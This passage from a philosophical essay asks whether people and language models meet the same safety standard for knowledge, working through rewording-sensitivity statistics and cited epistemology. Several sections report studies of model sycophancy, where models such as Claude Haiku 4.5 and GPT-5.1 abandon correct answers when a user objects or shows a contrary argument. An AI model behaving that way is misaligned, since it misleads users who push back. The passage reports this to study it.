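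A standard that allows no errors can reject most of the correct answers given by someone who is usually right. Suppose a person answers a question correctly, but each of 20 other wordings has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer. The chance that the person would answer all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the person's correct answers would fail the test. If the standard required correct answers to at least 18 of the 20 wordings, 92 per cent would pass.

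The choice of 20 rewordings is arbitrary, and with 100, fewer than 1 per cent of the answers would stay correct under all of them. Because a question can be worded in endless ways, any fixed chance of error would eventually leave no belief safe. Anyone who allows no errors therefore has to say either that most wordings are too remote to matter or that errors are not independent.

Errors may well cluster, and clustering changes the result a great deal. The average error rate is 5 per cent in every row of the table.

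| Where the errors fall | Answers that survive all 20 rewordings | Answers that survive at least 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has a 5% chance of failing each time | 36% | 92% |
| Half have a 10% chance and the rest never fail | 56% | 84% |
| A fifth have a 25% chance and the rest never fail | 80% | 82% |
| A tenth have a 50% chance and the rest never fail | 90% | 90% |
| One rewording trips everyone up and the others trip nobody | 0% | 100% |

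If the errors are concentrated in a few fragile answers, choosing a standard of 100 or 90 per cent makes little difference, because those answers fail either way. The choice matters most when one bad rewording causes all the errors. Roper's double-negative question about the Holocaust was a milder case.

The human evidence is mixed on whether these effects cluster in particular people. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 14 per cent of moral judgments reversed. If every judgment had been equally likely to reverse, about 40 per cent of participants would have reversed none of their six judgments and another 40 per cent would have reversed one. The actual figures were 46 and 33 per cent, so reversals clustered only slightly. Clustering was much stronger among Asch's students, who gave in 37 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, but fewer than one in 200 would have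 held out if all had been equally likely to give in on each of the 12 rounds.

Neither study reworded factual questions, where errors may cluster among people who were guessing. If lucky guessers make all the errors, as in the earlier calculation for true-or-false questions, a standard that allows no errors still counts everyone who knows a fact as knowing it. But if people who know a fact also slip occasionally, the standard is hard to meet. For 95 per cent of their answers to stay correct through 20 rewordings, they could slip only about once in 400 times. With an error rate of 1 per cent, spread evenly, only 82 per cent of their answers would meet the standard.

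GPT-5's errors were also concentrated in certain questions. If all its correct answers had been equally sensitive to rewording, the share it lost to a single paraphrase suggests it would have lost between 21 and 41 per cent of them over Yu and colleagues' five paraphrases. It actually lost between 12 and 26 per cent.

In *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, the philosophers Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio explain that allowing some errors creates its own problems. One problem is that someone who believes their lottery ticket lost because of the odds would know that it lost, since the belief is true in almost every nearby situation. They suggest that this may be acceptable, since much of what we ordinarily claim to know involves similar risks. But anyone who adopted the safety condition because it explains the lottery case would lose a main reason for having it.

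A standard that tolerates some errors also allows someone to know several things without knowing what follows from them. Suppose someone has ten beliefs, each of which survives 90 per cent of rewordings. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only 35 per cent of the time. The person could then know each of the ten facts without knowing that all ten are true, even after correctly inferring it.

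A tolerant standard can also let in lucky beliefs. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a pyromaniac who expects a match to light because dry matches of that brand always have. This match would not have lit by friction, but a freak burst of radiation lights it. The belief is true by luck, like that of someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment. It still passes the tolerant standard, because in most nearby situations the match lights normally.

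Pritchard's version at least handles the lottery case, because he considers a winning draw very close to a losing one. Applied to wording, it would forbid errors under plain paraphrases, which are very close to the original question, and allow a few under convoluted ones. People are much more likely to pass that test than one that includes every double-negative phrasing.

We would still have to decide which wordings are close. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions of Safety*, distinguishes what could have happened in the specific circumstances from what normally happens. If an interviewer must read a fixed script, no other wording could have come up, so on the first notion even an answer that the slightest rewording would change counts as safe from rewording. The parity argument depends on how people normally ask the question.

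### Wrong answers without false beliefs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a car coming but could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead, and so had no belief about the car. That possibility does not make their actual belief unsafe, because only a false belief would do so. A person's original belief may therefore still be safe if a rewording leads them to give a wrong answer that they do not believe.

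People's beliefs are not always obvious. In 1966 Colin Radford described a student named Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When asked for the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, he correctly says 1603, though it feels like a guess. He gets many similar questions right and concludes that he must have known some history after all. Radford thought Jean had known the date without believing it. Keith Lehrer and David Armstrong replied that the case was not clear enough to test a theory of knowledge. Armstrong wanted to settle the theory on firmer evidence and then see what it implied about Jean.

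Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked passers-by on a university campus about a version of the case in which Kate has studied the date carefully and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87 per cent said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37 per cent said yes.

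But the survey's results also depended heavily on wording. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent of people said yes, more than twice as many as when the question used "believed". They suspect that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed". If changing one verb makes that much difference, we can't tell from the survey whether Kate had a belief.

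Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that Kate did believe her answer. They distinguish thoughts that people consciously endorse from information available to their minds. Most adults believe that 7 + 5 = 12 in the second sense even when asleep, and knowledge requires this kind of belief. Kate still has the date in memory, which is presumably why she "guesses" right. Her panic only masks the belief, as careful packing keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Rose and Schaffer report that when they repeated the survey and made this sense of belief clear, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief.

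This is probably the better account, and it implies that some flips are harmless. If Kate had written "1613" instead, she would have given a wrong answer without believing it, and she would probably have remembered the right date later that day. Most people who misread the double negative about the Holocaust were in a similar position, as were many of Asch's students, who gave in much less often when they could answer privately.

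Someone who stands by the wrong answer can't be excused in the same way. In Bottoms and colleagues' experiments, some people who had overlooked an error in a question later repeated the error when nothing was misleading them. They seem to have acquired a false belief, even if the right one was still in memory. It would be reasonable to ignore a wrong answer only if the person corrects it without help when asked again in plain words.

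This excuse fits Rose and Schaffer's account better than Radford's. On Radford's account, Jean knows the date but has no belief about it, so he has no belief that could be safe or unsafe. The safety condition would then have to apply to his answers, and misread questions and panicked guesses would count against knowledge.

### Same basis or different basis

Some rewordings produce false beliefs, but these may have a different basis from the correct ones. A student in Loftus and Palmer's experiment who wrongly believes there was broken glass may have inferred it partly from the word "smashed". Another student may correctly believe there was none, relying only on her memory of the film. The first student's mistake does not show that the second student's belief is unsafe, because the two beliefs have different bases.

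The same defence works for models. Kim and colleagues' models often seemed to choose whatever option the question mentioned instead of working out which category fits the case. The models' mistakes on leading questions therefore need not count against their correct answers to neutral ones.

However, this defence makes correct answers to leading questions look less safe. If going along with the question is a separate basis, many respondents also rely on it when the question happens to name the right answer, and it is a very unsafe basis. Mistral 7B, for example, was right about three times as often when the question named the right category as when it named a wrong one. People who tend to agree with whatever they read, as De Lima and colleagues' participants did, have the same problem.

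The generality problem is the old question of how narrowly to describe a basis. Williamson describes bases very narrowly and does not require people to be able to tell one basis from another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would say that seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases. Concluding from a ring that someone is married is one basis if the person wears it reliably and another if they don't.

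A case about eyesight shows why he does this. Someone looks at a pencil on a desk and walks backwards until it is only a blur. From there, they might mistake it for a pen. If looking from far away were the same basis as looking from close up, that possible mistake would mean they did not know it was a pencil even when standing next to it. Similarly, reading a plain question and struggling through a convoluted one could be different bases, even if the reader doesn't notice the difference.

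Broad descriptions make the condition much stricter. Suppose Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card reads "Oranges are fruits," and the next reads "America is a province of Australia." Pat does not seem to know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have produced a false belief about something else. Some of Williamson's formulations give this result.

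That seems right for Pat, but it would be far too strict for general knowledge. If remembering school science counts as a single basis, anyone with a false belief about electrons does not know that the centre of the Earth is hot.

We should be able to identify a change of basis without checking which answer was right, for example because the question contained extra information or required a calculation. By this test, the word "smashed" changes the basis, but an ordinary paraphrase doesn't. Without such a test, we could excuse any wrong answer by describing the basis more narrowly. If every sentence were its own basis, a wrong answer to a reworded question would never count against a correct one. But someone who read the right time from a stopped clock would also pass, since looking at 8:14 would be one basis and looking at 8:15 another.

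Williamson would not accept such a test as decisive. He holds that whether two situations are similar enough to matter depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, reporting a talk by Hawthorne, points out that this protects the theory from counterexamples, because nobody can show that a piece of knowledge is unsafe without an independent way to tell which situations are close. Williamson's view would also make the safety condition useless for the dispute about models, because someone already convinced that people know things and models do not could treat the same rewording as close for a model and remote for a person. The parity argument needs a version of the condition that we can apply before deciding who knows what.

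### Scepticism and intellectual virtue

We could also keep a strict standard and accept that people know much less than they think. Philosophers had a similar debate about virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of reliable abilities or good intellectual character. Alfano, in *Epistemic Situationism*, argues that these three claims cannot all be true:

1. Almost everyone knows quite a lot.
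2. Knowledge is true belief that people acquire and keep through intellectual virtue.
3. Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because trivial and irrelevant features of a situation affect them too much.

The parity argument creates the same conflict, with safety in place of virtue. Alfano's evidence for the third claim includes Asch's experiments and studies of mood. People may resist a mistaken group only if someone else has already disagreed with it, or be open-minded only when in a good mood. He doubts that such limited courage or open-mindedness deserves to be called a virtue.

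Alfano (2014), in *Expanding the situationist challenge to reliabilism about inference*, applies the argument to what people know by inference. He claims that people form most of their inferential beliefs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than intellectual virtues. He takes it as certain in that paper that people know a lot by inference, so he rejects the virtue theory. In *Epistemic Situationism*, however, he recommends withdrawing many claims to inferential knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. His argument does not clearly apply in either work to a remembered fact such as the capital of Germany, and he thinks the research gives little reason to doubt ordinary perception.

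*Vicious minds* (Olin and Doris, 2014) develops a similar challenge. According to Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, Olin and Doris infer from psychological studies that slight changes of situation make an enormous difference to how people think. Virtue epistemologists must then either require impressive abilities for knowledge, which people turn out not to have, or require only the abilities people do have, which makes the theory much less appealing. The safety condition faces much the same trade-off, because allowing a tenth of rewordings to fail makes the standard easier for people to pass but also lets the lottery belief pass.

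Olin and Doris's challenge need not lead to scepticism. Doris and Amaya (2018), reviewing the collection *Epistemic Situationism* under the same title, explain that someone who accepts the psychological evidence can still say that people gain knowledge in the right circumstances, while doubting that virtue explains it.

Axtell replies that the selected studies are too narrow to support such general conclusions about human thinking. He also thinks we shouldn't ask whether heuristics are reliable without saying where people use them. A quick, intuitive judgment can be very reliable on the kind of problem it suits. Sosa similarly compares intellectual ability with driving. Bad weather and heavy traffic can unsettle good drivers, but nobody concludes that there are no good drivers. On this view, someone might be competent at answering plain questions about geography without being competent at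 understanding double negatives.

Doris and Amaya agree that such competence exists, but they ask whether people can take credit for a success that depended on circumstances they neither chose nor knew about. Someone who happened to get the plain question might be in that position. For the safety condition, though, credit is less important than how easily that person could have been asked a question that would have given them a false belief.

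John Turri and Pritchard respond to Alfano by saying that knowledge requires less ability. On Turri's account, it is enough that a true belief comes from an ability that does better than chance. Alfano doubts this and gives the example of a student who has no idea which of four answers is right. She asks her teacher to eliminate two. She had already dismissed one of the remaining two for no good reason, so she picks the other. She is now confident and happens to be right. Alfano says that Turri and Pritchard would have to count this as knowledge.

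A safety condition that allows one error in ten still excludes this student, since she could just as easily have dismissed the right answer. We can therefore relax the condition considerably without counting every belief that does better than chance as knowledge. Alfano notes that philosophers who define knowledge by reliability usually mean rates above 90 per cent, and sometimes 99 or 99.9 per cent. An answer that is wrong in 5 per cent of rewordings would meet the 90 per cent threshold but not the other two.

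Most of the large effects on factual questions involve misread questions, unused knowledge or half-known facts, so the evidence from these questions does not require general scepticism.

### Small chances of error

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio present a different threat, which applies even to beliefs that never change in an experiment. Quantum physics gives a dropped marble a tiny chance of passing straight through the floor. If every possible outcome counted as nearby, nobody could know that their marble would land on the floor. The natural reply is that such a strange event is too remote to matter. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio show that this reply fails if we also accept that anything with a high chance of happening could easily happen:

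1. A vast number of people each drop a marble, and each correctly believes that it will land on the floor.
2. With enough marbles, there is a high chance that at least one will pass through.
3. So there is a nearby situation in which one does, and the person who dropped it has a false belief.
4. If knowledge allows no errors in nearby situations, that person does not actually know where their marble will land.
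5. Everyone else is in the same position, so none of them knows either.

Whether one person knows where a marble will land would then depend on how many strangers were dropping marbles, which is absurd.

The arithmetic is the same as for the 20 rewordings. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also give an example that is closer to an error of memory. Someone makes a million deductions in a row, each with a one-in-a-million chance that their brain will slip without their noticing. The chance of at least one slip is about 63 per cent.

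One solution is to allow some errors, which has the drawbacks already described. Another is to assess each belief only by what could easily have happened to that belief, so that strangers' marbles don't matter. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider this a serious option, though it too would probably mean that someone can know many things separately without knowing that they are all true. This second solution does not help with rewordings, because 20 versions of one question all test the same belief.

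Williamson rejects the assumption that anything with a high chance of happening could easily happen. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), he argues that safety depends on which possibilities are close, not on how probable they are. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he accepts that people often know many independent things about the future, each with a small chance of being false, but points out that this raises problems for almost every theory of knowledge.

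Williamson supports this with the ordinary meaning of "safe". If being safe from gunfire only meant having a low risk of being shot, someone could be safe and be shot anyway. They could also be safe from each of a hundred gunmen but not safe from being shot, because the small risks would add up. Both sound wrong, so he concludes that being safe means there is no nearby possibility of being shot. A marble passing through the floor would go so strongly against the usual trend that it may not be a nearby possibility. On this view, people can sometimes know something objectively improbable, for example that every one of a vast number of marbles will land on the floor.

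Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that Williamson's view separates safety from danger as we normally understand it. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it could surely break down easily. Williamson's view is easier to accept for marbles than for washing machines, and answers that change with the wording of a question are more like washing machines. It may be reasonable to ignore a slip that happens once in a trillion times, but when an ordinary paraphrase gives someone a false belief 5 or 10 per cent of the time, the error doesn't go against a trend strongly enough to count as a remote possibility.

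### Three standards compared

The strictest standard in the table counts every wrong answer under any equivalent rewording. The other two count only false beliefs formed on the same basis, so misreadings that a follow-up question would correct don't count. The middle standard, adapted from Pritchard's, allows no false beliefs in very close situations, which include plain rewordings, and allows them in at most a tenth of all rewordings. The loosest standard has only the one-in-ten limit, which applies to rewordings and to other nearby situations.

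The middle standard seems the most defensible because it still excludes the lottery belief and people can probably meet it for facts they have learned well, though nobody has tested whether they can.

| Standard | Human beliefs that pass | Model beliefs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers under any equivalent rewording | Few. Even the belief that the Holocaust happened fails for at least 23% of the people who would express no doubt in answer to a plain question. | At most the 74% to 88% of GPT-5's correct answers that survived five difficult paraphrases |
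| No false beliefs under plain rewordings, and few under others | Probably well-learned facts, such as the capital of Germany, but not guesses | Probably many of GPT-5's correct answers, but nobody has tested them with plain paraphrases and follow-up questions |
| False beliefs in at most a tenth of nearby situations | Also facts that people occasionally get wrong, and the belief that a lottery ticket lost | Also facts that a model occasionally gets wrong, and the same lottery belief |

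## Reasons for holding people and models to different standards

If a person's answer and a model's answer are equally likely to change, then under the middle standard either both know or neither does. To say that only the person knows, one has to find a difference that the error rate doesn't capture. Candidates include a lack of concern for truth and the fact that one model answers millions of people. To justify different standards, a difference must be real, bear on knowledge, and distinguish models in general from people in general. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because both models and people vary a great deal among themselves.

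### What makes a comparison fair

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes competence, which is what a creature or system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. His example is that babies expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at an object resting on a surface. Yet they drop their toys as if they didn't know this, which may be only because they have poor control of their hands.

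Firestone recommends making tests fairer by giving machines human limitations, by giving people machine limitations, or by using different materials for each group when the same ones would test different things. An experiment he ran with Zhou illustrates the second. Image-labeling programs had confidently given some meaningless patterns labels like "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

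The wording experiments contain similar mismatches. A model that must answer at once, with its reasoning turned off, is like a person who can't reread the question. Typing errors may also be a bigger change for a model than for a person, because a model receives text in chunks and a misspelling can replace one familiar chunk with several unfamiliar ones. A human reader may not notice the misspelling.

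Unfair tests can make people look better than they are compared with models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure.

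In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) describes a related bias he calls anthropofabulation, which is judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of how well people do. The parity argument is partly an attempt to correct this bias. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the same problem for tests of grammar, where researchers tend to excuse people's slips as performance errors but treat models' slips as evidence that they lack competence. Researchers could excuse both kinds of slip or count both, but they need a reason to excuse only one.

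There must be limits on which failures can be excused, or none would ever count against anyone. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. A model's factual error counts against it if its process for retrieving the fact is unreliable, but may not count if the error arose because the question also required counting letters. This test is similar to asking whether the right and wrong answers have the same basis.

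A fair test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone concludes that we can be more confident of a difference once we have ruled out the obvious alternative explanations.

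### Indifference to truth

Pritchard thinks that models make a different kind of error from human experts. A confused expert is still trying to give accurate information, and an expert who deceives has a view about what is false. Pritchard argues that a model that invents a fact is neither confused nor deceiving, and he adopts Johan Fredrikzon's term for this, "epistemic indifference". His evidence is that models usually back down as soon as a user objects, whereas he would expect a liar to insist.

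The charge is close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech without concern for the truth, unlike a lie, whose teller cares about the truth enough to hide it. According to the University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, many philosophers have argued that the word fits AI output better than "hallucination" because a model that produces a falsehood is working as designed. Pritchard (2026) also examines the charge in *AI and Bullshit*.

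Backing down from a false statement is weak evidence that a speaker is indifferent to the truth, because someone who cared about it would do the same. An indifferent speaker would back down just as readily from a true statement, so it is useful to compare how often a model gives up wrong answers with how often it gives up right ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user objected to a model's answer, and compared the results with the same conversations without the objection. Six models answered questions about a small program that repeatedly updates two counters. An objection made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers far more often than right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, and 65 points when the user only expressed some doubt. When the user stated the opposite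 answer, Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points.

The models also responded to objections differently. Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15 per cent of replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91 per cent after most of the polite objections. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with working ended on the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any working. When it replied without working to a user who had stated the opposite answer, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time.

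Haiku 4.5 fits Pritchard's description well, but Sonnet 4.6 does not, at least on arithmetic. Arithmetic is a favourable case because a model can work out the answer again, which it can't do for a fact like the capital of Germany. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, objections led two small models away from correct answers much more often than towards them. The two rates are not exactly comparable, since a model that abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one, but they are not evidence of concern for truth.

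Models in general don't back down quickly, and some hardly back down at all. Huang and Zhang also asked ten models about 240 short moral stories, and Claude Opus 5 kept its verdict whatever the user said. Others were more sensitive to one kind of objection than another. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often in response to an opposite opinion and 22 points more often in response to doubt. Standing firm doesn't prove concern for truth either, since a stubborn speaker may be as indifferent to it as a compliant one.

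Ordinary people also answer plenty of questions without much concern for whether they are right. Many of Asch's students gave an answer they could see was wrong, and according to Converse, a large part of the public answers survey questions more or less at random. Pritchard could fairly reply that he is talking about experts in their own field, but the parity argument is about ordinary people.

Even if a model is indifferent to the truth, its beliefs may still be safe. A thermometer, Pritchard's own comparison, has no concern for the truth, yet a good one does not easily give a false reading. Pritchard argues that indifference makes a model likely to produce falsehoods easily, in surprising ways. Researchers can test this prediction by counting errors. If a particular model's answer about Germany is hard to dislodge, its indifference has not made that answer less safe.

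Pritchard also stresses that models produce their answers by completely different mechanisms from human thought and memory. Millière and Rathkopf would call it mechanistic chauvinism to conclude from this alone that a model lacks competence. They imagine a model that has learned a general way of adding that differs from the human one. This model can add, whereas one that had only memorised a long list of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the list. Competence depends on how widely the method works, and rewording questions is one way to test that.

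### Triggers that give no reason

People's answers often change for fairly sensible reasons, such as misreading a double negative or taking "75% lean" as a hint. But many models have changed their answers because of a typing error or a different order of options, neither of which is a reason for anyone to change an answer.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports some odd examples from GPT-4. The model multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 per cent of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17 per cent when they were spelled out in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". It also did better at a simple calculation when the instructions began with an extra sentence that told it only to return an answer based on an input. GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures don't show how current models perform.

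McCoy and colleagues argue that training a system to predict the next word makes it better at producing likely text than unlikely text, even when likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. Their explanation may have held up better than these figures. They conclude that we should study language models as a distinct kind of system and not as if they were people. This is a reason to expect models to have different triggers from people, but it doesn't show that those triggers do more damage to knowledge.

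People's explanations of their own answers are also less trustworthy than they seem. Buckner describes experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose between options and researchers then secretly hand them the one they rejected. Most people readily explain why they chose the option they were handed. He also cites patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. If researchers show only the right hemisphere an instruction to walk, the patient gets up, and the left hemisphere, which handles most language, supplies a plausible reason, such as wanting a Coke. So people who explain why their answer changed may not know the actual cause.

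A better test is whether the new wording gave the person a reason to change their answer, whatever they say about it afterwards. People fail this test too. The typeface of the question about Noah's ark affected whether they answered correctly, and the order of trolley problems affected professional philosophers' judgments. Not all models respond to changes that give them no reason to answer differently. For example, reordering two gambles hardly affected the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested.

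People may also be insensitive to a trigger because they can't perceive it. Tiny changes to images can fool machines but not people, and Firestone points out that people often can't see these changes. Part of the difference between people and machines comes from the eye. Elsayed and colleagues tried to fool image classifiers that viewed pictures through a simulated human retina. To make the classifiers label a cat as a dog, the researchers had to alter the picture so much that people who saw it briefly also tended to call it a dog.

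Reasons matter to the safety condition because a rewording that supplies new information changes the basis for the answer. If the rewording supplies no new information and could easily have come up, a wrong answer to it counts against safety. Users often make typing errors, so a chatbot's answer is unsafe if a typing error would overturn it. Few people type in alternating capitals, so that failure is much more remote. For one of the two small models mentioned above, asking "Are you sure?" overturned more correct answers than citing an authority did. Users often ask that question, and it gives the model almost no information about the answer.

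Being misled is a better excuse for changing an answer than having no reason at all, but this distinction applies to individual errors, whether a person or a model makes them. A model misled by a user has the same excuse as a person would, and people get no special protection when their answers change for no reason.

### Signs of a belief behind the answer

Someone who believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany would say so when asked, go to Berlin to see the parliament, notice the mistake in a guidebook that put the government in Hamburg, and probably still believe it next year. We seldom check more than the answer, because we know a lot about how people work. Millière and Rathkopf observe that experiments on people depend on this background knowledge and that we aren't justified in assuming the same things about models.

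A model could show something similar. Researchers could test whether it uses the fact in tasks that never ask for it, such as planning a visit to the German parliament or correcting a guidebook. The tasks would have to be given in separate conversations and in more than one style and language. A model that named Berlin in a quiz but sent the visitor to Hamburg would have at best a very thin belief about the capital. The models in Lehmann and colleagues' study failed a test of this sort when they picked the river that was shorter by their own figures.

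Getting the same answer twice in one conversation is poor evidence that a model believes it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from an imaginary second model and asked again. In some trials they left its first answer in the conversation, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

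On average, the model changed its answer 13 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32 per cent when it couldn't. It never changed a visible answer that the advice didn't contradict. Much of its apparent conviction therefore came from seeing its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare this with people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. They also set the difficulty so that the model would be right about 75 per cent of the time. If it either knew a latitude or guessed, it knew only about half of them, and its other answers didn't reflect any belief.

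Huang and Zhang found better evidence that something lasting lies behind a model's answers. They asked each model about the same moral story 21 times, and sometimes presented an answer it had given in only a minority of attempts as its answer so far. When a user then stated the opposite view, nine of ten models went back to their usual verdict more often than when the user said nothing, by 32 to 77 points. The wording of the objection made little difference. The objection seems merely to have given the models an opportunity to return to a settled leaning.

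A settled leaning should also be harder to shift where it is stronger, as it is in people. Huang and Zhang found that a user's contrary opinion moved the ten models about 40 points more on stories where their answers had been fairly evenly divided than on stories where they had always answered the same way. Most of the older models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested had shown no such pattern. But Claude Sonnet 5 still gave way about 17 points more often under this pressure even on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed.

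These results concern moral verdicts, so they don't establish that models have stable beliefs about facts. But they make it harder to claim that a model's answers never reflect anything except the wording of the question. Shi and colleagues' finding that some facts have more stable internal representations than others also weakens that claim.

Memory is a poor reason to hold people and models to different standards. A chatbot may keep nothing from one conversation to the next, but what it learned in training stays the same until its developer changes it. A person with severe amnesia may also forget today's conversation and still know the capital of Germany.

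Some philosophers would question whether we need to find a belief before attributing knowledge. *Knowledge and true belief*, a post on a philosophy blog, discusses the view that knowledge is a distinct mental state, not belief plus other ingredients. It notes that psychologists routinely list knowing alongside wanting and believing, and that children talk about knowledge before they talk about belief. This evidence is about how we *attribute* knowledge, so it can't settle whether a model has any. We would also still need a belief to apply the safety condition.

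The most important proposed difference is that people have beliefs and models may not, because a model without beliefs knows nothing, however stable its answers are. But changes in a model's answers when a question is reworded can't establish that it has no beliefs. The same tests could in principle show that a model has a stable belief about Berlin and none about an obscure city's latitude.

### Seeing the conflict and repairing it

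Comparing two versions of a question side by side can help people notice that they are the same, but it corrects only some of their inconsistent judgments. In *Fallible but improvable*, side-by-side comparison removed only about 13 percentage points more of people's inconsistent moral judgments than having them judge the cases again one at a time, and nearly half of the inconsistencies remained. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study did no better when told to think about other ways of describing the case. Knobe can see that his intuitions about the disease problem conflict, but he still has them.

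Factual mistakes are probably easier to correct, at least when they come from misreading. Most of the apparent doubt about the Holocaust disappeared when Gallup asked a plainer question. But in Bottoms and colleagues' experiments, some people who overlooked an error later repeated it.

Most of the evidence on models comes from tests that use arguments rather than paired wordings. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written on request in another conversation. The models then gave up between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 giving up 23 per cent. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the models had little chance to examine the argument before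 answering.

Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by 7 points on average, and by 19 points for one small model. This resembles choice blindness, where people defend a choice because they mistakenly believe they made it. The resemblance is loose because the models really had written the argument.

According to Nikeghbal and colleagues, Kim and Khashabi found that models often give in to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick the correct response with both shown side by side. This is close to the human ability in question, and it suggests that the order and setting of a challenge can hide a model's ability to judge it. It would be useful to know how often such a model also recovers the right answer on its own.

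Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes corrects a faulty solution when a user doubts it. Huang and Zhang gave it a worked solution to an arithmetic question, presented as its own, with an error in one step. When a user expressed doubt, it corrected the solution in 57 or 38 per cent of cases, depending on how forceful the user was. It abandoned a sound solution in only 6 or 4 per cent of cases, so the corrections were not blind agreement with the user. However, the test used just 21 questions, and some of its results did not clearly hold up on new ones.

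None of these experiments had a person and a model each choose between their own conflicting answers to two wordings of a factual question. Such a test would need a control, because choosing at random between a right and a wrong answer gives the right one half the time. Researchers could show the same pairs of answers to respondents who hadn't given them and see whether those respondents chose correctly as often.

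How a wrong answer gets repaired also matters for safety. A person who answers a plain follow-up correctly, without being told that anything was wrong, probably had the right belief throughout. Someone who gets it right only after seeing that two answers conflict may know the fact now, but could easily have gone on believing the wrong answer. The same is true of a model, except that what it learns in a conversation may be lost when the conversation ends, so the next user can get the same wrong answer. That is a reason to check the model's answers again, but it doesn't make its original belief any less safe than a person's.

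### One model and millions of users

A popular model answers far more people than any human adviser could, and many of them may word their questions similarly. If a common wording makes the model answer wrongly, many people get the same wrong answer, and they can't discover the error by comparing answers. Suppose three people answer a question independently and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least two of them are wrong is about 0.7 per cent. If three users put the question in the same words to one model that is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, with random sampling switched off, they get the same answer, so the chance that all three are misled is 5 per cent.

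Human errors aren't fully independent either. Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and schoolchildren who use the same textbook learn the same mistakes from it. So this difference between people and models is one of degree, though a large one, and it applies only to models that many people use, not to a small model on one person's laptop.

Shared errors are a strong reason to be careful about relying on a model, but a much weaker reason to say that it doesn't know something. Pritchard's newspaper also has many readers, and a misprinted lottery result would mislead all of them, yet he still thinks that they learn the result from it. A larger readership makes it more important for the newspaper to be careful, but it doesn't make a misprint a closer possibility.

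Some philosophers, such as Jason Stanley, hold that what is at stake can affect whether someone knows something. Even on that view, the number of users has no obvious effect on what a model knows, because the users are the ones with something at stake. A patient deciding on an operation may need better evidence than someone playing a quiz, whether the answer comes from a model or from a doctor on television. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, but treats that as a separate matter from comparing them fairly.

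### A person and a model with the same error rate

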